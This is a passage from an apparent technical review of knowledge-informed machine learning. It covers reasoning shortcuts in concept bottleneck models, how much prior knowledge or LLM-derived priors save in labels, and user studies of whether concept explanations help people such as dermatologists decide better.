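Marconato and colleagues tested this idea with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums allow only one wrong reading, yet all three methods scored 0.0 on the digits when trained on sums alone. They scored 38 to 78 with products alone and 98 to 100 with both.

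Adding a second task needs no concept labels, but someone must find one with the right structure and collect its answers. It can also be hard to check that the tasks together rule out wrong concepts. If the training set contains only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the sums and products right, although Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview presents those two tasks as sufficient in this case.

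### Redrawing the picture

Reconstruction needs no extra labels. It works against shortcuts that merge concepts, because a network that reads both 4 and 6 as 5 has lost the information needed to redraw them. In the table of six readings, this excludes the rows for $s = 1$ to 4. The last row remains because it gives all five digits different readings. Similarly, of the 36 consistent readings of all ten digits, only the correct one and a complete exchange of even and odd digits keep every digit distinct.

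The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. Reconstruction alone left the digit scores at or near zero, and it lowered the sum scores of two methods. Reconstruction also requires training a second network. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider it impractical for street scenes, because redrawing a pedestrian would first require separating the person from the background.

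If a network keeps every digit distinct, a user could rename its outputs afterwards using a few labelled pictures. This would fix the last row of the table but not the four before it, where two digits share a name.

### Networks that report their doubt

When a shortcut cannot be excluded, the model's output can at least reflect the uncertainty. In the example, the six readings fit equally well, so for a picture of a 0 the model should assign a probability of 1/6 to each digit from 0 to 5.

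Most networks of this type incur a high loss if they give that output, because they predict each concept independently. The readings of a 0 and a 6 have to match to produce the right sum. If the 0 is read as 2, for example, the 6 must be read as 4. With independent probabilities of 1/6, the readings match only one time in six. The loss is then 1.8, whereas full confidence in any one of the six readings reduces it to zero. Training therefore pushes the network towards a confident answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

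*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) mentions three remedies. The first, bears, trains several networks with a penalty that makes them interpret the concepts differently, then averages their outputs. If the networks agree on "green light" but disagree on "pedestrian" and "red light", the user knows to be wary of the last two. The second trains a single network to give equal probabilities to concepts that the data cannot tell apart. The third uses a network that can represent dependencies between concepts. NeSyDM, for example, fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

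For bears, 5 to 10 networks are enough, and NeSyDM matches or beats it with only one, according to a 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, who include developers of both methods. Neither method corrects the concepts, but their uncertainty shows which concepts are most worth labelling. With bears, choosing labels this way reduced shortcuts with fewer labels.

The same overview lists four remedies researchers have tried on the BDD-OIA photographs: concept labels, labelled examples to compare with, entropy, and concept labels inferred from the answers by logic. None of them prevented every shortcut. Separate reading, which worked well for digits, would require a program that first finds each object in the street.

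### When the network also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model usually learns the rule that maps concepts to classes instead of receiving a fixed one. This leaves more room for error, because a wrong concept and a wrong rule can cancel out. Suppose a network is trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. It could label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and learn a rule for just those two values. All its answers would be right, but its concepts would not distinguish a 2 from an 8.

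In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory to such joint shortcuts and derived conditions for recovering both the concepts and the rule. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the model learns the right rule.

### Whether pretrained models reduce the problem

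A pretrained model has learned its concepts from far more than the answers to one task. Matching millions of pictures to captions probably requires telling red lights from pedestrians, so it acts like both concept labels and a second task. Marconato and colleagues (2026) expect some benefit for this reason, but their overview cites studies in which image-text models failed to identify basic visual properties. CLIP's results in rsbench are also discouraging, with a score of 99 for the answers about shapes but 32 for the concepts. However, CLIP is an old model, and the training in rsbench still used only the answers.

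If the pretrained model labels the digits directly and a fixed rule adds them, the sums cannot cause a shortcut, because they play no part in deciding what "4" means. The remaining errors are ordinary misreadings. If someone instead trains new concept outputs on top of the model's features using only the sums, all six readings in the example still fit the data perfectly. Good features may make the right reading easier to learn, but the sums do not favour it.

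A related problem arises when a language model also writes the rule. The overview describes work by Stein and colleagues (2025), who prompted models to produce both the concepts and a program that uses them. Some of the concepts did not match the input, but the programs still reached high accuracy. The theory of shortcuts does not yet cover such systems, because it assumes a separate concept network and a rule.

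## How many examples knowledge saves, and when it lowers accuracy

Addition has no exceptions, so a network that learns digits from their sums can be wrong only about the digits. Most knowledge about recognition tasks is less reliable than arithmetic. Whether it helps depends on how wrong it is and how many labelled examples the network has. Simple mathematics shows how these two factors interact.

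### Ruling out candidates

Suppose a learner must pick one model from a finite set $H$ of candidates, one of which is always right. It picks any candidate that gets all $n$ training examples right. A candidate that is wrong in more than a share $\epsilon$ of all cases gets $n$ independent examples right with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon n}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|\,e^{-\epsilon n}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

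$$n \ge \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

With a million candidates and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 337 examples are enough. If a rule eliminates 999 of every 1,000 candidates, 199 examples are enough. The rule saves $\ln(1000)/0.05$, or about 138 examples, however many candidates there were at the start.

By this formula, 138 examples is almost nothing for a neural network. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula gives a bound of about 444 million examples. To halve that, the knowledge would have to cut the number of possible settings to roughly its square root. Real networks need far fewer examples than this because gradient descent strongly favours some settings over others, so the bound is a poor guide to how much labelling a rule saves in practice.

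The formula also stops applying if the rule eliminates the correct candidate. The error then can't fall below that of the best remaining candidate, no matter how many examples are used.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, take the preferences of training into account. They weight each model by the probability that training ends there. If $P(K)$ is the probability that ordinary training produces a model that obeys the rule $K$, then adding a true rule changes the chance of reaching the correct model to

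$$P_{\text{with rule}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{P_{\text{without}}(\text{correct})}{P(K)}$$

A rule raises the chance of success only if some training runs would otherwise break it. If half of them would, the rule doubles the chance. This is consistent with the earlier findings that the semantic loss had almost no effect when every image had a label and that the rule about "but" added little to ELMo. By the same reasoning, the most useful rules exclude simple wrong solutions that a network would otherwise tend to find, such as recognising a marsh bird by the reeds behind it.

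The formula assumes that training with the rule gives the same results as ordinary training with the rule-breaking runs removed. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that this may not hold, because an extra loss term can change the course of training unpredictably and even make the correct model harder to reach.

### A guess that is slightly wrong

Much knowledge is only approximately true. Take the simplest case, estimating a single number such as the average bill length of a species, in units where individual birds vary with a variance of 1. A field guide gives a value that is wrong by 0.5. The average of $n$ measured birds has an expected squared error of $1/n$. Averaging that figure with the field guide's value, at equal weight, halves both errors before squaring, which gives

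$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{n} + 0.5^2\right)$$

This is smaller than $1/n$ only when $n$ is below 12, so the field guide helps someone who has measured five birds but lowers accuracy for someone who has measured fifty. If its value were wrong by only 0.25, it would help someone who had measured up to 48 birds.

Most of the harm comes from the fixed weight. One can instead count the guess as $k$ extra birds, so that its weight, $k/(n+k)$, shrinks as measurements accumulate. These are the expected squared errors:

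| Birds measured | Measurements only | Equal weight | Guess counts as 4 birds | Guess counts as 20 birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.195 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0650 | 0.0096 | 0.0139 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0628 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |

Counting the guess as four birds is best here, because four is the variance divided by the squared error of the guess. Nobody would know that error in advance, but overrating the guess does limited damage. Compared with not using the guess, counting it as 20 birds raises the mean squared error by at most 56%, at a sample of around 33 birds, and by only 6% at 1,000. Giving the guess and the sample average equal weight makes the error at 1,000 birds 63 times as large.

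Something similar can happen in a network. If the training loss averages the errors on labelled examples and adds a knowledge penalty with a fixed weight, the penalty keeps the same influence however much data there is. If the loss sums the errors instead, the penalty's influence shrinks as the data grow.

In Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction results, the network built with prior knowledge was far ahead with few examples but slightly behind with many. The trainable regular expressions also lost their lead as data grew, but never fell far behind.

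### Hints and wide networks

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a researcher at Caltech, worked on this question in the early 1990s under the name "learning from hints". A hint is anything known about the correct function apart from the training examples, such as the fact that a picture and its mirror image belong to the same class. *Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1995) represents hints by virtual examples. For the mirror hint, a virtual example could be any picture, labeled or not, paired with its reflection, and the error would be the difference between the network's two answers.

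When there are infinitely many candidates, the counting argument above needs another measure of their variety, usually the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. *Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) analyses how a hint changes this number. It also defines a second VC dimension for the hint itself, which estimates how many examples it takes to learn the hint. The network therefore still needs examples to learn a hint, even when those examples don't need labels.

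Sill and Abu-Mostafa, in *Monotonicity Hints*, tested a hint on two real tasks. One was to predict which of 666 credit-card applicants would default, and the other was to predict how much 345 patients drank from five blood tests. The hint was that each input pushes the answer in one direction only, as when a higher salary always makes default less likely, other things being equal. Averaged over 200 random divisions of the data, the results were:

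| Method | Credit: wrong predictions | Drinking: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 23.7% | 0.873 |
| Network | 24.6% | 0.920 |
| Network, stopped early | 23.4% | 0.871 |
| Network with hint | 21.8% | 0.830 |

The improvement is small but clear. The early-stopped network is the right baseline because early stopping also guards against memorising the training set, although 100 of its 550 credit examples had to be held out of training to decide when to stop. The hint contained little human knowledge because the meanings of the credit inputs were confidential. Sill and Abu-Mostafa instead fitted a linear model to the training data to find out whether each input should raise or lower the output. They did not test the hint with the directions reversed.

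They also point out that such a hint can help even when it is not quite true. It prevents the network from learning any real exceptions, but when examples are few and noisy, it may prevent more errors than it causes. The same trade-off applies to the field guide's value.

A more recent analysis covers networks trained on labels and a knowledge penalty together. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, summarise the quality of the knowledge in one number, $Q$, the error a network would have if it learned perfectly from the knowledge alone. Let $t$ be the error one is willing to accept. If $Q$ is no larger than $t$, the network needs no labels at all, only unlabelled examples to which the knowledge applies. Otherwise, rearranging their result gives

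$$\frac{\text{labels needed with knowledge}}{\text{labels needed without it}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{t}{Q}\right)^2$$

Knowledge with twice the acceptable error cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, but knowledge with ten times the acceptable error cuts it only to 81%. The same rough knowledge therefore saves a much smaller share of the labels when the acceptable error is low. Labels can also be wrong, and if the labels and the knowledge are both inaccurate enough, no amount of data guarantees reaching the acceptable error.

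The ratio compares two upper bounds and omits constant factors, so it is not a forecast for any particular network. The proof also requires extremely wide networks. The required width scales as a small distance raised to the power $-(11b+4)$, where $b$ is the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the exponent is −8,628. Yang and Ren acknowledge that much smaller networks are enough in practice and that explaining why is an open problem.

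### Asking a language model for the guess

These ideas are easiest to test on tables of data, where a simple model has one adjustable number, or coefficient, for each column. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models to guess the coefficients. For example, how much does a county's cancer death rate rise when the rate of new cases rises by one unit? They collected 50 guesses from each of 12 model variants and averaged the guesses of each variant into a prior, $\mu$. In its simplest form, their method then minimises

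$$\text{error on training rows} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j (\beta_j - \mu_j)^2$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of column $j$. With every $\mu_j$ set to zero, this is ridge regression, a standard method that keeps coefficients small, and Langseth and colleagues used it and its equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes as their baselines. They chose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out parts of the training data.

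They then tested the models on new rows from the training population and on a different population. In the cancer data, for instance, the training counties were all in the southern United States and the shifted test covered the other regions. The table shows improvements over the baseline on one split of the data, measured as reductions in squared error for house prices and cancer deaths and as increases in AUC for heart disease and diabetes.

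| Data | Training rows | Gain on familiar data | Gain on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 242 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Boston house prices | 284 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Diabetes | 316 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Cancer deaths by county | 1,106 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Income (Adult) | 27,124 | – | no useful effect |

With a few hundred rows, the prior improved predictions everywhere, so it mostly made up for a shortage of data. With 1,106 rows, it no longer improved predictions for southern counties but still did for the rest of the country, presumably because the model could not learn from southern data alone which patterns were local. The 3.9% figure is favourable, since the average over 50 splits of the data was 2.4%. With 27,124 rows, the method gave the prior almost no weight.

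The crossover argument predicts this pattern, but the five datasets differ in subject, noise and number of columns as well as size, so they can't show the effect of size alone. Training on 300, 1,000 and 10,000 rows of the income data would be a much better test. It is also unclear why the prior had no effect on that data. It may have had nothing to add, or it may have held information about the new population that did not show up because $\lambda$ was chosen on the old one.

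Langseth and colleagues ran unusually thorough controls, attaching the guesses to the wrong columns or flipping their signs at random, and choosing $\lambda$ again each time. The real prior did significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons, so its content clearly mattered, unlike the content of most facts Fu and colleagues gave to language models.

The source of that content is less clear. The researchers wrote hints into the prompts about the signs of the most important coefficients. Four of the datasets are well-known public benchmarks, which the language models may have memorised. In the house-price data, one model gave exactly the same value in all 50 samples for four of the 11 coefficients.

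### Checking a prior before trusting it

A prior taken from a language model can also lower accuracy. Langseth and colleagues compared 48 combinations of language model and method on each dataset, and the worst combination was always less accurate than using no prior. For cancer deaths, results on shifted data ranged from 2.9% worse to 6.1% better than with no prior. Choosing the combination that did best on familiar data avoided the harmful priors but missed the best one, giving a gain of 2.1%.

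Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, build such a check into the method, which they call Statsformer. A language model gives each column $j$ a relevance score $v_j$, which becomes a penalty on using that column:

$$w_j = (v_j + \epsilon)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At $\alpha = 1$, a column with a score of 0.1 gets about ten times the penalty of a column with a score of 1. At $\alpha = 0$, every penalty is 1 and the scores have no effect. Statsformer trains several kinds of model at several values of $\alpha$, always including zero. It divides the data into parts and uses each model to predict the part left out of its training. It then finds the weighted average of their predictions that best fits the left-out parts, and retrains the models on all the data.

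If the scores are misleading, the models that ignore them should get most of the weight, and they did in tests with deliberately bad scores. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the result is almost as good as the best weighted average of all the models, including those without a prior. The proof assumes that errors and predictions are bounded and that the final retraining changes little.

"Almost" means within a margin proportional to $\sqrt{K \ln(MK/\delta)/n}$, for $M$ models, $K$ parts and $n$ examples. With 20 models, five parts and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.62 for 100 examples and 0.06 for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small datasets, where a prior could help most. The check also doesn't protect against a change of population, because all the left-out parts come from the same population as the training data.

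### Guidance early in training

Just as the weight on the knowledge can be reduced as data accumulate, the knowledge can be applied for only part of a single training run. Abu-Mostafa's *A Method for Learning from Hints* already proposed schedules that change the emphasis on each hint according to how well the network has learned it.

Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, tested the timing on a toy task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Small networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they get new ones right, a delay known as grokking. Howe's guidance was an extra loss that pulled together the network's internal representations of number pairs with the same answer. Training lasted up to 50,000 passes through the data:

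| Passes with guidance | Runs that learned the task | Typical speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.7 times |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 10 of 10 | 2.1 times |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 1.9 times |
| All | 8 of 10 | 1.25 times |

Guidance worked best when it was early and brief. According to Howe, longer guidance worked less well because it also makes the network's weights grow, which slows learning. The content of the guidance mattered too. When it grouped the pairs at random, none of 20 runs learned the task, and when it grouped them by the tens digits of the two numbers, only one of 15 did.

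Holding the overall size of the weights at its best value made ordinary training as fast as guided training. Guided training was still less sensitive to a badly chosen size. Each 10-unit increase in size slowed ordinary training about 31-fold but guided training only 1.22-fold.

Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, found that timing also matters in language models with up to 1.07 billion parameters. Their guidance arranges a model's representations of numbers along a helix, a shape that trained models use for addition. In a 53-million-parameter model that saw few addition problems, the guidance raised accuracy on new problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. They used the best learning rate for each version and repeated the comparison with eight seeds. Guidance toward a helix with the numbers shuffled made the model worse.

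Guidance worked best when it ran from 5% to 40% of training, rather than starting at the first step. In separate tests on partly trained models, it helped most while a model was learning to add and did harm once the model had learned. "Early" should therefore probably mean while the network is learning the relevant skill, which may not be at the start of training.

Both studies measured how quickly a network learns from a given set of examples, so their gains reduce the computation needed, not the number of labels. The same is true of Brust and Denzler's early lead on CIFAR-100.

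### From tables and toy tasks to photographs

For tabular data, a fact such as "higher blood glucose makes diabetes more likely" corresponds to one coefficient. No single pixel in a photograph corresponds to a red shoulder patch, so a network must first learn to detect the patch, and it can learn false concepts at that stage. The baselines also differ, because a ridge regression starts with no information about the subject, whereas a pretrained image model already separates hundreds of bird species.

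The crossover should also occur with photographs, because it follows from combining a noisy estimate with a biased one. However, the 12 birds and the 27,124 rows can't be used to estimate how many photographs make a class tree or a rule unnecessary. The results on tables are most relevant to the last layer of a concept bottleneck model, where each weight links a named concept to a class and a language model could reasonably guess the weight's sign.

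The timing results are even harder to apply to other problems. Howe knew in advance which features solve the task and says the equivalent for natural data is untested. Hong and colleagues tried their method on 36 subjects, including months, places and taxonomies. Among the shapes that did not reveal the answers, only those for numbers and months produced reliable gains.

### What a fair test of data efficiency needs

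A fair test needs full learning curves, because a method can raise accuracy with five pictures per class and lower it with fifty. The curves for concept bottlenecks and part templates would be easier to interpret if they extended down to a handful of examples, the range relevant to users with few labels. The count of labels used should include those used for tuning.

Each point on the curve needs several runs with different seeds, each using a new random sample of training pictures, and every method should be trained on the same samples. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two averages of eight independent runs has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a gain of one percentage point is barely distinguishable from chance.

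The baseline should be a pretrained network, tuned as much as the informed one. Equal tuning matters because Howe found that one well-chosen setting matched the speed of the guidance. The test also needs a shuffled-knowledge control, with many random draws and fresh tuning for each, as Langseth and colleagues used.

Finally, the test should count the human work. Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022), in *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, are enthusiastic about combining knowledge with data, but they note that building models from knowledge often takes a lot of manual work specific to one problem. Let $n_0$ be the number of labelled pictures the baseline needs for a given accuracy and $n_K$ the number the informed network needs. Knowledge saves work if

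$$c_K + n_K\,(c_L + c_A) < n_0\, c_L$$

where $c_K$ is the effort of writing the knowledge down, $c_L$ that of labelling one picture, and $c_A$ that of any extra annotation per picture, such as marking the bill. If a rule really saved 138 labels that take ten seconds each, and needed no extra annotation, it would have to take less than 23 minutes to write.

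## Whether people understand and benefit from the explanations

Knowledge can still be worth building into a model if it helps people use the model, even when it doesn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed for training. Researchers have tested this in five ways. They ask people which explanation they prefer or how much they trust the model, and test whether people can predict its answers, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with its help.

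People can prefer an explanation that is less useful for predicting what a system will do. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people tried to predict the actions of a computer-controlled agent. Their predictions were more accurate with a decision tree than with a written description, but they preferred the description.

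### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations that add up weights for the concepts in a picture. One explanation of the answer "bedroom" uses 37 concepts, adding 4.2 for a bed and subtracting 1.5 for a coffee table. The 125 participants, recruited online, guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. One group saw ten example pictures per class. The others ticked the concepts they could see, and a program turned the ticks into a score for each class.

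| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the third column uses the class that scored highest on the concepts a participant ticked as that participant's prediction. The test used only pictures for which the true concepts lead to the model's answer, so a participant who ticked the concepts perfectly would have scored 100%. More than a third of the predictions were wrong because people misjudged the concepts. The lead over example pictures is small, given that results varied by more than 20 points between participants.

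When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32, far fewer than the 112 in the original bird model. But their results support a maximum below 32, since people took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions were no better.

They also found that an explanation can depend on the pictures used to produce it. Some methods explain a trained network by running it on a second set of pictures with concept labels and looking for correlations. For the same network, the concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one such set, and plaything and road with another. A participant could easily read either list, but at most one could accurately describe the network.

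Many concepts were also harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The median precision score was 2.3% for the CUB bird concepts and 65.9% for the species. The gap probably overstates the difference in difficulty, because a single layer had to predict the concepts from general-purpose features. Still, it fits Saralajew and colleagues' finding that bird models often recognise the species first and infer the concepts from it.

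### Paths down a class tree

A path such as "animal, mammal, cat" is much shorter than a list of 32 concepts. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, produce such paths by turning the last layer of an ordinary network into a tree, which they call a neural-backed decision tree. The layer already has a vector of weights $w_k$ for each class. A clustering program joins the classes with the most similar vectors into groups, then joins those groups, and so on up to the root. Each group's vector $n_i$ is the average of its classes' vectors. If $x$ is the picture's feature vector, the probability of moving from group $i$ to its subgroup $j$ is

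$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\langle n_j, x\rangle}}{\sum_{c \text{ under } i} e^{\langle n_c, x\rangle}}$$

As in hierarchical cross-entropy, the probability $p(k)$ of a class $k$ is the product of the probabilities along its path. Further training with cross-entropy on $p(k)$ makes the choices near the top of the tree more reliable. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 77.09% accuracy with this tree, 74.08% with a tree from WordNet and 75.92% with no tree.

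The method uses human knowledge only to name the groups in the tree. After building the tree, the program labels each group with the most specific WordNet term that covers all its classes. The network may group birds with planes because both appear against the sky, and WordNet has no good noun for that group. People can read the path through the tree, but the labels may not describe what the network responds to.

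Ordinary users seem to like decision trees. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, one participant called a decision tree "the most logical one", though another thought it would be hard to explain to family. Wan and colleagues ran three surveys comparing their decision paths with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer.

In the first survey, people saw explanations for three pictures and had to find the one the model had got wrong. They succeeded in 237 of 600 attempts with the tree and 87 of 600 with saliency maps. The tree's result is nearly three times better, as Wan and colleagues say, but random guessing would have succeeded about 200 times. The tree therefore helped only a little, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The survey left out the last step of each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur, so nobody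 could have spotted those errors.

The second survey used pictures so blurred that people identified only 27% of them unaided. They then saw two conflicting answers, one from the tree with its decision path and one from another model with a saliency map. Each model was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 40%. People sided with the tree 52% of the time and with the other model 28% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted, because the tree was right no more often than the other model.

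In the third survey, both models gave the same answer and people were asked to choose which one to trust. Of those who chose, 65.9% preferred the tree, and 73.5% did when the shared answer was wrong.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these models as decision aids. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had six concepts. Each participant classified ten items and received no feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly.

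Bogani and colleagues assigned people to four kinds of help. This table shows how often the participants were right:

| Help | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

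The approximate figures follow from the other averages and could be off by four or five points because of rounding. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant.

All three kinds of help raised accuracy on emails, but only the two that included concepts raised it significantly on sparrows. Concepts did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either study compared with showing people only the model's answer. Someone who copied the model would have scored 80%. The comparison with unaided people is less reliable for sparrows, because attention checks removed many participants, mostly from the unaided group.

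When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This is the best evidence in the study that readable reasons help people reject a wrong answer. The same benefit did not appear in the sparrow study, where the concepts seem to have made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

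About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is significantly higher than the 79% for the answer alone, but only narrowly ($p = 0.049$). The people who edited may have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of participant made no comparable difference for emails, but diligence may matter more in an unfamiliar task.

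The concepts did not raise trust. People with editable concepts were more confident about sparrows than people without help, but those who used the editing feature rated the model slightly lower than people who saw only its answer did when comparing it with a human novice. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because wrong concepts tended to make people reject correct answers when they could see the concepts but not edit them.

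### Reasons for a melanoma diagnosis

In one study, such reasons did not clearly make doctors more accurate, although doctors should be better at judging them. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that detects features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its reasons as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis, and to 73.2% when the reasons were added. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

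The reasons did increase the clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This rise could again be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasons helped clinicians notice errors. This is the clearest case of a readable explanation raising trust without improving decisions.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The system's reasons raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Chanda and colleagues point out that this system was more accurate than the earlier one and showed only the reason it was most confident of, not all of them. The participants also had fewer other tasks. If the shorter list helped, that would fit what Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

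The dermatologists always saw the reasons on their second look at the images, so the second look itself may also have helped. The 2024 study used the same order without a clear gain, which is some evidence against an effect from the second look. Adding a group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would show whether the second look helped.

### Corrections by people and by programs

Neither melanoma study let doctors correct the system. In most papers on correction, a program makes the corrections, as in Koh and colleagues' original experiments. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a rise from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB under the heading "Human Intervention", although the corrections were automatic. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same term for adding a leading concept of the correct class to a picture's caption, which requires knowing the answer. *Less Annotation, More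 Interpretation* (2026), on cancer images, describes its corrections more carefully as an "oracle" analysis and leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs using a model that showed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider they could adjust. Seven of the doctors made 93 changes in total, about three per image on the images they changed. Simulations often make many more corrections than this, and *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that models may need many corrections before accuracy improves much.

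The doctors' changes mostly kept the concepts as accurate as before or made them more accurate, but they generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered its answer. The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%. Nearly half of the changes were experiments, such as moving a slider partway to see what would happen. A simulation of error correction leaves out such experiments. With only 12 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

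The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. The model was right on 70% of the study's images, so Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But doctors may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 non-experts play blackjack with a model's advice. Some players were given sliders but no saliency maps. Among those advised by the less accurate model, players who used the sliders made the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for players who did not. With the more accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. The groups were small, and the overall difference was not significant.

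Bogani and colleagues show how far a simulation can be from real use. Given the true concepts, their sparrow model identified all 59 test birds, so a program that corrected every error would have reached 100%. This was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen six concepts whose recorded values differ between the two species. Participants changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, and they also changed 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the pictures where they made a change and 79% of the others.

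Changing concepts brought no gain for emails, roughly as a simulation would have predicted. The email model's accuracy on its full test set was 92.3% with its own concepts and 93% with the true ones, so there was little to correct.

People can make very effective corrections when they know the right values. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommendation system whose accuracy improved by 20% to 47% when users edited its concepts. The users were presumably correcting a description of their own interests, which they know better than anyone else does.

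### Useful reasons that may not be the real ones

People can prefer or trust an explanation as long as it is readable. But it can show them that the model is relying on the wrong evidence only if it is also faithful, which participants in these studies could not check directly. The second melanoma system of Chanda and colleagues has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features it lists as reasons, so those features may not have determined the diagnosis. Dermatologists still did better with them. A list of relevant features can direct a doctor's attention to the right part of a mole even if the network used something else.

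The sparrow study has a similar gap. Participants could read and edit the model's concepts, but some of the names they saw did not match what the model had learned. It had learned "brown crown" and "buff nape" from the CUB labels, but participants were shown them as "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow", which are different features. A person who corrected "crested head" after looking carefully at the bird could have given the model a wrong value for the crown's colour.
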